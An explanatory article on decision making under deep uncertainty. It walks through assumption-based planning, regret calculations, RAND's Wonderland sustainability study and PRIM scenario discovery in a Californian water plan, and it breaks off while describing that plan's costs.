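# Robust decision making and exploratory modeling for testing AI plans that are only partly achieved

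## Plans, assumptions and deep uncertainty

Robust decision making, scenario discovery and info-gap analysis are methods for judging a plan when nobody can confidently forecast the conditions it will face. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, developed the first two, and Yakov Ben-Haim of the Technion in Israel developed info-gap analysis. Planners have used these methods mostly for water supply, climate policy and engineering design. A few researchers have recently tried them, or similar ideas, on plans for the arrival of very capable AI.

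All three methods start from the fact that a plan depends on assumptions, some of which will probably fail if the plan is long or ambitious. If the plan goes ahead with one or more of its assumptions or intermediate goals unmet, it is partly achieved, and the practical question is how much of the intended benefit remains.

### Deep uncertainty

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes gave the standard definition of deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (RAND, 2003). Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities of its main variables, or the value of the possible outcomes. They took the phrase from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The idea is older, since Frank Knight had already distinguished calculable risk from incalculable uncertainty in 1921.

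Because deep uncertainty includes cases where the parties "cannot agree", a decision can be deeply uncertain even when each party is confident. For example, two ministries that share a decision may each be quite sure of their own forecast, but the forecasts conflict and neither ministry can persuade the other.

*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019), a handbook of the field, places deep uncertainty on a scale with everyday examples. Picking a supermarket queue involves probabilities. Keeping an umbrella in the car prepares for a small number of scenarios without using probabilities. Under deep uncertainty, there are many plausible futures and no agreed way to rank them, or, at the extreme, people know only that they do not know.

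The usual way to plan is to make a forecast and then choose the action that does best if the forecast is right. The handbook calls this "predict-then-act" and uses the Channel Tunnel as a cautionary example. Most of the traffic studies left out competition from low-cost airlines and the ferry operators' freedom to change their prices. The forecasts were far too high, with devastating results for the project. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, its trains still carried fewer passengers than the studies had predicted.

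Robust decision making (RDM), RAND's procedure, starts with a proposed strategy rather than a forecast. Analysts test the strategy against many possible futures to find the conditions under which it fails. Only then do they ask how likely those conditions are, or whether changing the strategy would remove the weakness. The hope is that people who disagree about the forecast can still agree on when a plan would fail, and work from there to a decision. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (Lempert, 2025) argues that analysis based on prediction can often undermine trust under deep uncertainty.

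Some climate policy experts object that if scientists decline to give probabilities, people who know less will supply their own. The tests also take time and money, and Marchau and colleagues concede that they add little where the uncertainties are well understood or the planner has few options.

From here on, "strategy", "plan" and "policy" all mean a course of action open to the planner, which may include rules for changing course later. A future is one complete set of values for everything the planner is uncertain about, including the choice of model if that is disputed. Each model run tests one strategy in one future.

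### Load-bearing assumptions and signposts

To test a plan against failed assumptions, a planner first has to find the assumptions. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) described a method for this that they had developed at RAND for the US Army. The Cold War had just ended, and the Army could no longer plan for one most likely future.

An assumption is important, in the sense used here, if its negation would lead to significant changes in the plan. The Army's draft doctrine assumed that its soldiers would fight alongside the forces of other nations, but the doctrine could stand if they did not. It also assumed that American long-range weapons would be effective, and it would be in serious trouble if they were not. The Army's drafters had not written down this second assumption. Of the 23 assumptions that they and the RAND team eventually agreed on, eight had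 been unstated.

Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced the term "important" with "load-bearing" for assumptions. An assumption is also vulnerable if some plausible event within the period of the plan could break it. The assumptions to worry about are both load-bearing and vulnerable. Dewar gives the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant patio, where one load-bearing assumption is that the other person is free that evening. This assumption is very vulnerable on a first date but fairly safe on a spouse's birthday. In a business example from late 2000, Dewar's team told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans seemed to assume the boom would continue. The head of planning was surprised, and the market turned before the company had finished thinking through a downturn.

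For each load-bearing, vulnerable assumption, the planners choose signposts, which are observable signs, fixed in advance, that the assumption is failing and the plan should change. Dewar and colleagues borrow an example from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a platform costing billions of dollars in the Troll gas field. The investment depended on high gas prices, which might drop if European countries abandoned an informal agreement to leave no more than 35 percent of their market open to Soviet gas. A political thaw could lead them to abandon it, so Shell's planners identified people whose rise in Moscow would point to a thaw, including Mikhail Gorbachev. They also made an extra effort to reduce the platform's cost. This was a hedging action, a step taken now in case the assumption fails. A shaping action is an attempt to keep the assumption from failing, as when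 a diner who assumes a patio table will be free phones ahead to reserve one.

A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake, but some assumptions do not have one. Participants in an Army workshop looked for a single event that would clearly show the Army had lost its leading role in keeping global stability, and found none.

Assumption-based planning gives the planner a list of weak points and some ways to address them. It does not estimate how much benefit would remain after a failure, so the planner needs a model for that.

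### Models for exploring

In the 1980s, people at RAND disagreed about how far to trust such models. Lempert describes one dispute in a chapter of the handbook by Marchau and colleagues. In the spring of 1982, a British task force was on its two-month voyage to the Falkland Islands, and everyone knew which forces would fight. Sceptics at RAND challenged the advocates of the institute's combat simulations to predict the war. The advocates declined, saying the models were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

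Bankes's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) distinguishes two uses of a model. A consolidative model combines the known facts about a system in one program, which can substitute for the system once experiments have confirmed it. Analysts run an exploratory model under many different sets of assumptions to see what follows from each. They don't treat any one set as the truth, or the model as a substitute for the system.

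Bankes (1992) gives the reasoning in an earlier RAND paper, *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*. Digital wind tunnels and simulations of nuclear explosions have succeeded because engineers could check them by experiment. A combat model of a third world war cannot be checked this way, and adding detail only makes it look realistic. Running the model can still reveal that harmless-looking assumptions have unexpected consequences. Each run is an experiment on the model, and its result is relevant to policy only as part of an argument. For example, if a policy fails even under assumptions chosen to favour it, an analyst can reject it without knowing which assumptions are true. Exploratory work still needs checking, but *Validation of exploratory modeling* (1994) applies the check to the research strategy instead of the model, by examining how the analyst chose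 a finite sample from an infinite number of models and cases.

### Two plans in eight futures

A small model is enough to introduce the measures. Suppose success depends on three assumptions, each of which either holds or fails, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 futures. Plan A scores 100 if all three hold and 0 otherwise. Plan B scores 70 if all three hold, 50 if one fails, 30 if two fail and 10 if all three fail.

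A strategy's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and that future's best available result. If all three assumptions hold, the best result is A's 100, so A has no regret and B has a regret of 100 − 70 = 30. If only assumption 1 fails, the best result is B's 50, so A has a regret of 50 − 0 = 50.

| Assumptions that fail | Plan A pays | Plan B pays | Regret of A | Regret of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
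| None | 100 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Plan B does better in seven of the eight futures, but that count doesn't show how likely those futures are. If each assumption holds independently with a probability of 0.9, A is worth 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9 on average and B is worth 64. At 0.8, A is worth 51.2 and B 58. The averages are equal at a probability of about 0.85. Two advisers who estimate the probability at 0.8 and 0.9, with no evidence to settle the matter, will therefore recommend different plans. They can still use the regrets to see what is at stake. Choosing A risks a regret of up to 50, while choosing B means a regret of 30 if all three assumptions hold.

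Some planners satisfice, meaning they seek a result that meets a stated requirement rather than the best possible one. Info-gap analysis builds on this by examining how wrong the best estimates can be before a strategy misses its requirement. With a requirement of 40, Plan B succeeds in four futures and Plan A in one. With a requirement of 80, Plan A still succeeds in one, but Plan B succeeds in none. Robustness is how well a strategy holds up over the futures considered, and as this example suggests, calling a plan robust means little unless the reader knows how robustness was measured.

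The two plans also differ in how failures reduce their benefit. Plan B has gradual loss, since each failure removes another 20. Plan A has threshold loss, which means the benefit vanishes once the number of failures passes a limit. Its limit is zero, so a single failure removes the whole benefit.

### One failure at a time

Testing a plan as designed and then breaking one assumption at a time reduces the number of tests but misses the futures in which several assumptions fail together. With three assumptions, it covers four of the eight possible futures, the one in which every assumption holds and the three in which only one fails.

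The short test is enough for Plan A, because A collapses at the first failure. It would not be enough for a Plan C that yields 80 if at most one assumption fails and 0 otherwise. C would beat B in all four tested futures, by 80 to 70 or 80 to 50, but in the four untested futures it would yield nothing, while B would still yield 30 or 10. Plans behave like C whenever one arrangement backs up another. For example, a hospital with mains power and a generator will pass a test in which either fails alone, but it will lose power if both fail.

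Dewar and colleagues recognized that if there are M ways for assumptions to fail, there are 2^M − 1 combinations of failures, but they recommended examining only the M single failures. Planners would consider a joint failure only if someone could clearly show that it needed special attention. With three assumptions, they would examine three of seven combinations, and with ten, they would examine ten of 1,023. Dewar and colleagues set this limit because planners had to imagine each failure as a world vivid enough to plan for, and experience in business suggested that more than six such worlds become unwieldy.

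There is good reason to consider only a few futures when people do all the work, but the reason is weak when a computer does the calculations. If a simple model has ten assumptions that each either hold or fail, a computer can easily run all 1,024 possible futures. If assumptions can fail by degrees, the futures can't all be listed, so analysts have to sample them. Bankes warns against sampling too thinly, because a smooth change in an input to a nonlinear model can make the result jump. A handful of runs around a best guess may therefore miss the point at which a plan collapses. One way to make sense of the thousands of resulting runs is scenario discovery, a statistical search for simple conditions that describe the failures.

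Plans for very capable AI look like good candidates for such tests. According to Marchau and colleagues, the effort is worthwhile when uncertainty is deep, the planner has many options, and the system is too complex for experts to link actions to outcomes by intuition. AI plans plausibly meet all three conditions. Such systems have never arrived before, so there are no past cases from which to estimate probabilities, and people disagree about how capabilities will grow, how governments would respond, and how to weigh earlier benefits against greater risks. The plans also depend on several assumptions holding together. An agreement to limit AI training, for example, helps only if inspectors can detect large training runs, enough countries comply, and researchers use the extra time to make the systems safer. A test that broke one assumption at a time would miss cases where several fail together.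 For instance, a discovery that made training much cheaper could undermine all three by making runs easier to hide, cheating more tempting and the extra time shorter.

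## Robust decision making in RAND's hundred-year study

RAND's first complete application of robust decision making to a long-term problem was a study of sustainable development, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. In it, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) examined how governments could act in the 2000s to keep both the economy and the environment healthy until 2100. They ran candidate policies through thousands of simulated futures, looked for those in which each policy failed, and revised the policies in response. They wanted to demonstrate a method and acknowledged that their model was too simple, and their consultation too limited, for a government to act on the results. The study is still worth following closely because it includes the strategies that failed and because its most successful strategy allowed for missing its own goal.

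### Framing the problem

RDM analysts begin by sorting what they know into four lists, which they call XLRM.

| List | What goes in it | Entries in the 2003 study |
|---|---|---|
| X: exogenous uncertainties | Factors outside the planner's control | Economic growth, the cost of cutting pollution, the fragility of the environment, birth and death rates, the values and abilities of later governments |
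| L: policy levers | Actions open to the planner | A pollution tax, later with milestones and a cost limit |
| R: relationships | How actions and uncertainties lead to results | The equations of a model called Wonderland |
| M: measures | Standards for judging the results | Four indices of human progress |

To fill in the lists, Lempert and colleagues read the literature on sustainability and picked out the assumptions behind each camp's case. The most pessimistic writers expected pollution and scarcity to put a physical limit on growth, while the most optimistic expected human ingenuity to overcome almost any such limit. Much of the dispute was about whether the economy would grow faster than the decoupling rate, which is the rate at which innovation reduces the pollution from each unit of output. If output per person grows by 3 percent a year and decoupling runs at 1 percent, pollution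 per person rises by about 2 percent a year, or roughly sevenfold in a century.

Wonderland is a small published model of the economy, population and environment. The team adapted it to cover a rich North (the OECD, an organization of mostly developed economies) and a poorer South. In each region, pollution equals population × output per person × pollution per unit of output. The environment can absorb pollution up to a certain level, which nobody in the model knows until the damage appears. Above that level, the environment's "carrying capacity" falls, slowly at first and then quickly, which slows growth and can raise death rates.

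Today's governments have one policy tool, a tax that speeds up decoupling but slows growth somewhat. Their policy stays in force until a later generation notices the damage. That generation learns the true state of the world and picks the policy that best serves its own values. It might pay to make the economy less dependent on nature and let the environment decline.

The team had considered and rejected more detailed models. International Futures, a widely used simulation of 162 countries, assumes that markets keep working throughout the century, so it cannot produce a future in which they break down or test whether a policy would prevent the breakdown. Wonderland was crude but could produce a wide range of futures.

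All four indices used the average annual improvement in output per person and length of life, discounting later years at 2 percent. One index covered the North and another the whole world, and each had a "green" version that also counted the state of the environment. On the ordinary world index, the twentieth century would score 2.1 percent a year, while the 1930s and 1940s would score below 1 percent. Losing one percentage point is therefore severe, roughly like a hundred years of improvement at the rate of the Depression and the Second World War.

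Lempert and colleagues judged strategies by regret. For strategy *j* in future *f*, scored on measure *m*:

Regret_m(j, f) = max_j′ Performance_m(j′, f) − Performance_m(j, f)

The maximum is the best score that any strategy *j′* in the comparison achieves in that future. A strategy counted as robust if its regret was small over a wide range of futures on all four measures. Regret depends on which strategies are compared, so a strategy with a dismal result has no regret if all the others do at least as badly.

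### Sixteen fixed strategies

The first 16 strategies each raised the decoupling rate by a fixed amount, using every combination of 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in the North and in the South. The team first varied growth and decoupling over a grid of 121 futures, kept every other input at a central value, and coloured each point by regret.

The Slight Speed-Up strategy, which added one point in each region, looked good on the ordinary index for the North. On the green world index it did badly in futures where growth outpaced decoupling, because it did too little. Crash Effort, which added two points in the North and four in the South, did well in those futures but imposed needless costs where pollution was already falling. The team then searched across all the uncertain inputs, starting from a hundred random points for each strategy and measure. Each of the 16 strategies failed badly on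 at least one measure over a wide range of futures.

Testing on a handful of scenarios would have given a different answer. The Global Scenario Group, which wrote scenarios about sustainability, had described a conventional future run by well-regulated markets, a "Barbarization" in which institutions fail, and a "Great Transition" to new values. The group argued that society needed the Great Transition to avoid the risk of Barbarization. When Lempert and colleagues reproduced one future of each kind in Wonderland, Slight Speed-Up had a regret of 0.1 percent or less in all three, on every measure. It also turned the Barbarization future into something close to the conventional one. However, the three futures were close together on the grid, and a slightly different set of assumptions made Slight Speed-Up fail.

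### Milestones, strict and relaxed

The team's next strategies committed governments to a result, rather than to a fixed amount of effort chosen before anyone knew how much was needed. Each strategy set a maximum gap between growth and decoupling in each region as a milestone for 2010, and adjusted the tax over time to reach it. The permitted gap was 0, 1 or 2 percentage points, or unlimited, which again gave 16 combinations. The strictest strategy, No Increase, allowed no gap in either region, so that pollution per person would stop rising. It cost nothing in a future where decoupling already kept pace with growth, and in other futures it required as much effort as it took to reach the milestone.

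No Increase looked robust on the grid, so the team searched for a future in which it would fail. Starting from 500 random futures, a search program changed the inputs step by step to raise the regret, which produced 1,502 futures. The team discarded 837 because their populations in 2050 were implausible, and took the worst of the remaining 665. In this future, output grows by 4 percent a year in the North and 7.5 percent in the South, and the environment can absorb nearly ten times today's pollution. But cutting pollution in the South costs several times what it has in the past. Southern governments keep pursuing the milestone despite the cost, and their economy collapses.

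Lempert and colleagues admit that this worst case is far-fetched, partly because it assumes that governments would stick to a milestone during an economic catastrophe. But it resembles what opponents of strict environmental policy warn about, and No Increase also failed in milder versions. With a moderate decoupling rate and most other inputs at their worst-case values, it failed once costs reached about three times the historical level.

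The team's answer was Safety Valve, which has the same milestone as No Increase but limits the cost to 1 percent of GDP a year in each region. If reaching the milestone would cost more, the government lowers the tax to stay within the limit and accepts missing the milestone. The idea came from a climate policy proposal in which a government would sell unlimited pollution permits at a fixed price, so that companies would never pay more than that price to comply.

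Safety Valve loses less than No Increase when a goal is out of reach, as an example with simpler numbers than the study's shows. Suppose a region needs three extra points of decoupling. If each point costs 0.2 percent of GDP, the region spends 0.6 percent under either strategy and reaches the milestone. If each point costs 2 percent, No Increase requires the region to spend 6 percent of GDP every year. Under Safety Valve it spends 1 percent, gains half a point and misses the milestone. It gives up the benefit of the other two and a half points but saves 5 percent of GDP. In Wonderland, policy costs slow growth, so the difference compounds over the decades.

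On the grid, Safety Valve did much better than No Increase where growth was high and decoupling was low, and performed similarly elsewhere. Relaxing the milestone makes the loss gradual as long as partial effort still brings partial benefit. But Wonderland's environment has its own threshold, and Safety Valve can fail by letting pollution cross it.

In the worst future the team found for Safety Valve, the Southern economy grows by 6.2 percent a year while its pollution per unit of output rises. Reducing that pollution costs eight times the central estimate, and people are extremely sensitive to environmental decline. The cost limit keeps the tax low, pollution grows, and waves of epidemics devastate the population. The best available strategy, which enforces a looser milestone with a gap of two points in each region, ruins the Southern economy but prevents the environmental collapse.

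| Strategy | Response if the milestone is too costly | Its score in its own worst future | Best score available there | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Increase | Pay whatever it takes | −7 | 6 | 13 |
| Safety Valve | Relax the milestone | −10 | −2 | 8 |

(Scores are on the green world index, in percent a year.)

Safety Valve has the lower regret even though its outcome is worse, because there are no good options in its worst future. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) described a safety valve as a way to ensure that emissions cuts happen without getting too expensive. The 2003 results support only the part about expense, because the cost limit is certain but the size of the cuts depends on how much the permitted spending can buy.

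The two strategies also rely on different assumptions. The team measured which inputs accounted for most of the variation in each strategy's regret. For No Increase, these were mainly growth, decoupling and the cost of speeding up decoupling. For Safety Valve, the most important were the fragility of the environment and the values and abilities of later governments. A planner who relaxes a milestone is therefore assuming that the environment can withstand the delay and that somebody will deal with the remaining pollution.

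### How likely would failure have to be?

The team stopped adding rules to Safety Valve and asked how likely its failures would have to be before a government should prefer another strategy. They spread 5,000 futures evenly over the ranges of the inputs and kept the 2,278 with plausible populations. Safety Valve had a regret above 2 points in 51 of them. The strategy with the lowest average regret in those 51 enforced milestones of one point in the North and two in the South, whatever the cost.

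Next, they gave each of the 51 failures a weight of φ and each of the other 2,227 futures a weight of 1. The expected regret of any strategy is then:

(2,227 × average regret where Safety Valve succeeds + φ × 51 × average regret where it fails) ÷ (2,227 + 51φ)

Safety Valve has the lower expected regret until φ reaches nearly 10. At φ = 10, the 51 failures have a combined probability of 510 ÷ 2,737, or about 19 percent. On these numbers, a government should keep Safety Valve unless it thinks the chance of such a future is close to one in five or higher. The people deciding don't need to agree on an exact probability, since estimates of 2 percent and 12 percent lead to the same choice.

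A panel of RAND experts, standing in for stakeholders, then proposed three surprises that might defeat the strategy: a leap in technology that doubled the decoupling rate, a global epidemic, and a generation that lived in virtual worlds and did not care about nature. None of them worsened the strategy's performance on the grid by much. The technology surprise had the most visible effect, lowering the critical value of φ to about 5, which corresponds to a combined probability of about 12 percent. Lempert and colleagues concede that with more time or a better process, the panel would probably have found a surprise that put the strategy in doubt.

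### The full cycle

RDM practitioners now describe the procedure as a cycle of five steps:

1. **Frame the decision.** The decision makers and others with a stake in the result fill in the XLRM lists.
2. **Run the strategies.** Analysts run each proposed strategy in many futures and store the results. The first proposal is often a plan that an agency already has.
3. **Find the vulnerabilities.** Analysts look for the conditions that separate the futures in which a strategy meets its goals from those in which it misses them, usually with a scenario discovery algorithm. These conditions become the scenarios that people discuss.
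4. **Weigh the trade-offs.** Participants compare strategies across those scenarios, for example by asking how likely a scenario must be before they would switch.
5. **Look for something better.** Participants and analysts devise new strategies, often by adding signposts and responses prepared in advance, or add new futures and test again.

People can return to any earlier step, including the framing. Practitioners call this "deliberation with analysis", in which participants discuss their aims and options, analysts calculate the consequences, and participants reconsider. The 2003 team went through the steps three times, first with fixed strategies, then with milestones and finally with Safety Valve. They used searches, sensitivity analysis and coloured maps to find the conditions under which strategies failed. They relied on regret throughout, but an agency with a legal standard may care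 more about whether it meets that standard.

More recent work keeps this approach and gives more prominence to conflicting aims. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes RDM as analysis with multiple scenarios and objectives that helps people manage uncertainty through the actions they choose, without relying on science to remove it first. Safety Valve fits this description because a government that limits its spending has less need to know in advance what decoupling will cost. In the essay on the Great Acceleration, the surge in human activity since about 1950, Lempert also emphasizes using more than one model (model pluralism) and having experts and participants produce solutions together. The 2003 study had neither several independent models nor real stakeholders.

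### Who chooses the futures?

An analyst who chooses the futures can influence which strategy looks robust, perhaps without meaning to. In the 2003 study, Lempert and colleagues chose the limits of the input ranges arbitrarily where data were lacking. If they had allowed for a more fragile environment, Safety Valve might well have failed in more than 51 futures, and a lower φ would then have been enough to justify abandoning it. The figure of "nearly 10" therefore depends on their sample as much as on the strategy.

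The method of picking futures mattered too. No Increase's worst regret of 13 points came from a targeted search for failures, while Safety Valve's 8 came from an evenly spread sample, after the team had removed the implausible populations. The two figures are therefore not a like-for-like comparison. When the team compared strategies on the same 5,000 evenly spread futures, without removing any, No Increase had the lowest maximum regret of all. Safety Valve still had lower regret in most futures, and No Increase did worse than taking no action in many of them. But a planner who cared only about the worst case would have chosen No Increase on that sample, even though the figures of 13 and 8 seem to favour Safety Valve. (Whether planners should care only about the worst case is a separate dispute about decision rules.)

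The first part of RAND's reply is to include doubtful futures at the start, because omitting an important future does more harm than including an impossible one. If a doubtful future decides the result, participants can examine it and remove it if it makes no sense. This is reasonable, but it leaves some room for favouritism. For example, Lempert and colleagues suggest that participants might remove Safety Valve's worst case, in which Southern governments place no value on human health. That may be right, but it would also remove the most striking evidence against the preferred strategy.

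Analysts can use history to limit their own discretion. In an early RDM study of carbon taxes and technology subsidies, the analysts kept only futures whose model runs reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000. The 1,611 futures that remained still differed by up to a factor of ten in their mid-twenty-first-century emissions, which left the analysts with plenty of choice.

The second part of the reply is that the analysts shouldn't choose alone. Stakeholders help write the XLRM lists, suggest futures that might break a strategy, and send the analysts back to change the model. By RAND's standard, a model fails if it can't represent a plausible future that a party to the debate puts forward. Wonderland did not meet this demanding standard. It did not include education, so anyone who thought schooling was the key to sustainable development could not test that view. The team said a real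 exercise would have to extend the model.

By then, RAND researchers had used maps of possible futures with real participants in planning public higher education in four American states. The participants were elected officials, university chancellors, and business, faculty and citizen groups. According to Lempert and colleagues, the maps helped these groups understand each other's projections and debate the trade-offs. But those projects covered shorter periods and only some of the steps in the cycle.

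Participation seems to be a good remedy for omissions that a participant can spot. It helps less with futures that nobody imagines, and someone still has to decide whom to invite. The objection doesn't justify going back to a single forecast, because a forecaster also chooses a future, and only one. With RDM, critics can at least see the ranges, change them and run the test again.

A harder case arises when people disagree about what the problem is. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, point out that analysts usually design their tools to compare choices within one framing of a decision, which makes the tools a poor fit for such disputes. They instead carried out the analysis separately for each of several worldviews drawn from cultural theory, an account of how social groups come to see risks differently. Linnerooth-Bayer (2021),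 in a commentary titled *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, welcomed this approach because it lets people take part without breaking with their community's values, which may be necessary for a lasting compromise. Analysts must still decide which worldviews to include.

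## Scenario discovery in a Californian water plan

Unlike the hundred-year study, the Californian study had a client. From about 2007, David Groves, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND worked with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California, whose long-term water plan did not allow for climate change. The agency had ambitious goals for recycling wastewater and refilling its groundwater basin. The RAND team treated how well the agency would meet those goals as uncertain, just like future rainfall, so the study included cases in which the plan was only partly achieved. The team used scenario discovery to find the conditions under which the plan failed.

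### The plan and its uncertainties

The agency served about 800,000 people and might gain another 300,000 by 2025. As Lempert (2008), in *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, reported, it drew 56 percent of its water from the ground and 32 percent from imports, while recycled wastewater supplied only 1 percent. Like most water agencies in the arid American West, it has a legal duty to show decades ahead that its community will have enough water. Its 2005 plan relied on local sources. By 2025 it would use 75 percent more groundwater and about 70,000 acre-feet of recycled water, more than a sixfold increase. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.)

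The team modelled the region's water supply and demand with WEAP, planning software from the Stockholm Environment Institute. Six factors were uncertain:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| Recycling goal | Missed, met or exceeded |
| Groundwater replenishment goal | Missed, met or exceeded |
| Future climate | Drier to wetter |
| New water conservation | −5% to +20% |
| Rain soaking into the groundwater basin | 20% less to no change |
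| Effect of climate change on imported water | Weak to strong |

The team's partners at the National Center for Atmospheric Research combined climate projections from 21 global models. Between 2000 and 2030, summers would probably warm by 0.1 to 2.1 °C, and winter precipitation could fall by as much as 19 percent or rise by as much as 8 percent. The researchers then resampled the local weather record to produce hundreds of weather sequences that followed these trends. The team had no comparable science for the two goals, so it asked the agency's planners and community members how likely the agency was to meet them.

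### Missed goals in wet and dry futures

The team first tried the traditional way of writing scenarios, in which analysts choose the two forces that seem most important and combine them. Their two forces were the climate and the agency's success in meeting its goals. The model gave these shares of years with shortages:

| Climate | Agency meets its goals | Agency misses its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly warmer and wetter | 0% | 0% |
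| Hotter and drier | 19% | 42% |

Missing the goals did not reduce reliability in the wetter climate, but it more than doubled the share of years with shortages in the drier one. A planner who started from a wetter climate with all goals met, tested the drier climate and the missed goals separately, and added up the effects would expect shortages in 19 percent of years when both occurred, less than half the true figure. The loss was still gradual, and the agency had enough water in more than half of the years even with a drier climate and missed goals.

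These four scenarios depend on the analysts' judgement about which two forces to combine. That may be acceptable in a small group that trusts its analysts, but it can cause trouble in a public dispute. Lempert (2012), in *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses*, notes that people who dislike a scenario's policy implications may call the choice of forces arbitrary. In one government exercise, participants split into three groups that interpreted the scenario axes in contradictory ways, and each published its own report.

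In scenario discovery, analysts choose the forces after running the model, by searching for the factors that best separate the failures from the successes.

### How PRIM works

The usual search algorithm is the patient rule induction method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. It works as follows:

1. Start with a "box" that contains all the futures. The sides of the box are limits on the uncertain factors, and at first they exclude nothing.
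2. For each factor, try removing a thin slice of futures from the low end of its range, and then from the high end. A typical slice holds about 5 percent of the futures still in the box.
3. Make whichever cut leaves the highest share of failures in the box.
4. Repeat, recording each successively smaller box, until very few futures remain.
5. Choose one of the recorded boxes as the scenario. If many failures lie outside it, set aside the futures inside and search the others for a second box.

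The method is "patient" because each slice is thin, so one poor early cut does little damage. The algorithm produces the series of boxes, but a person chooses among them using three measures. Coverage is the share of all failures that are inside the box. Density is the share of futures inside the box that are failures. Interpretability is how easily people can understand the box, which analysts usually judge by counting the factors it restricts.

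In symbols, if a box contains *n* futures, of which *f* are failures, and there are *F* failures in total:

coverage = *f* ÷ *F*, and density = *f* ÷ *n*

Lempert describes another study that shows how the measures trade off. It examined American research on low-carbon energy and counted a future as a failure if limiting greenhouse gases to 550 parts per million cost the US economy too much. The analysts assumed three possible levels of progress for nuclear power and two for each of seven other technology groups, which made 3 × 2⁷ = 384 futures. Using PRIM, they found that progress in carbon capture and storage mattered most, followed by progress in transportation and in buildings. The counts below follow from the density and coverage percentages that Lempert gives for the three boxes.

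| Technologies with too little progress | Futures in the box | Failures in the box | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 384 | 77 | 20% | 100% |
| Carbon capture | 192 | 77 | 40% | 100% |
| Carbon capture and transportation | 96 | 62 | 65% | 81% |
| Carbon capture, transportation and buildings | 48 | 45 | 94% | 58% |

Each restriction halves the box because these technologies have only two levels. The first restriction excludes no failures, since all 77 involve poor progress in carbon capture. Adding the next two makes failure almost certain inside the box but leaves 32 of the 77 failures outside it.

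The best box depends on how it will be used. Someone who wants a warning of every possible failure needs high coverage and can tolerate false alarms, but high density matters more to someone about to pay for a remedy that is useful only if the plan would otherwise fail. Lempert chose to illustrate the middle box, which has a simple interpretation: unless both carbon capture and transportation improve, the target could be unacceptably expensive, whatever happens to wind, solar and nuclear power.

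Benjamin Bryant and Lempert made this choice a routine part of the method in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2010). Their example was a proposal, known as 25×25, for the United States to get a quarter of its energy from renewable sources by 2025. They plotted coverage against density for boxes that restricted one, two, three or any number of factors, and Lempert (2016) reproduced the curves. Users can see from such curves how much accuracy a more complicated scenario would add.

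### Dry, flashy and low on recycling

For the water agency, the team ran the 2005 plan in 200 futures up to 2030. The agency's managers and constituents counted the plan as failing wherever it led to shortages. Of the six uncertain factors, three were enough to describe the failures, and all three conditions had to hold together:

- precipitation falls by 10 percent or more;
- the amount of rain that the agency can capture as groundwater falls by 3 percent or more;
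- the recycling programme misses its goal.

The team named this scenario Dry, Flashy, Low-Recycling, where "flashy" describes rain that runs off quickly without soaking into the ground. If all three conditions occurred together, the plan would run a serious risk of shortages. Otherwise, it should do reasonably well.

This result is more specific than the earlier comparison of wet and dry climates, which treated the agency's goals as a single package. The box includes the recycling goal but not the replenishment goal. Recycling was therefore more important for avoiding shortages, although the plan could usually succeed without meeting the recycling goal if enough rain fell and soaked into the ground. A manager with limited staff could reasonably give recycling priority. Replenishment may still matter, because PRIM leaves out factors that add little to the description of failures in a particular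 set of runs.

The team then tested three ways to strengthen the plan: more replenishment, more efficient water use, or both. Extra replenishment turned a slight average deficit in the bad scenario into a surplus. But measures that protect the agency in a dry future can leave it with more capacity than it needs in a favourable one. The team weighed the cost of shortages against that of excess capacity and calculated that extra efficiency was worth buying immediately if the Dry, Flashy, Low-Recycling scenario had a probability above 25 percent.

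If early action saves *S* in the bad scenario, which has probability *p*, and wastes *W* in the favourable one, it lowers expected cost when *pS* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*. At *p* = 0.25, the two are equal when *S* is three times *W*, so a planner with a threshold of 0.25 considers the avoidable shortages three times as costly as the avoidable spending.

Using the climate models and the judgements of agency staff and stakeholders, the team put the probability of the bad scenario at 30 percent, which was above the threshold, but not by much given how uncertain the estimate was. Lempert concluded that none of the four plans looked robust. The team went back to the agency's managers and developed plans that could change over time.

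### Acting now or waiting for a sign

The next round measured failure by cost instead. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes 200 futures, all with falling precipitation. For each future, the team added up the costs of supplying water and of any shortages over 35 years. They priced a shortage at the likely cost of buying extra imported water in a drought, about 2.5 times the normal import price. A plan failed if the present value of its total cost exceeded $3.75 billion, about 20 percent more than the agency would pay if all its planning assumptions held.

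In one benign future, the agency spent $3.3 billion on supply and had no shortages. In an adverse one, it spent $3.4 billion on supply and another $1.9 billion on shortages, for a total of $5.3 billion. If the agency followed its 2005 plan without changing it, the cost exceeded the limit in about 120 of the 200 futures.

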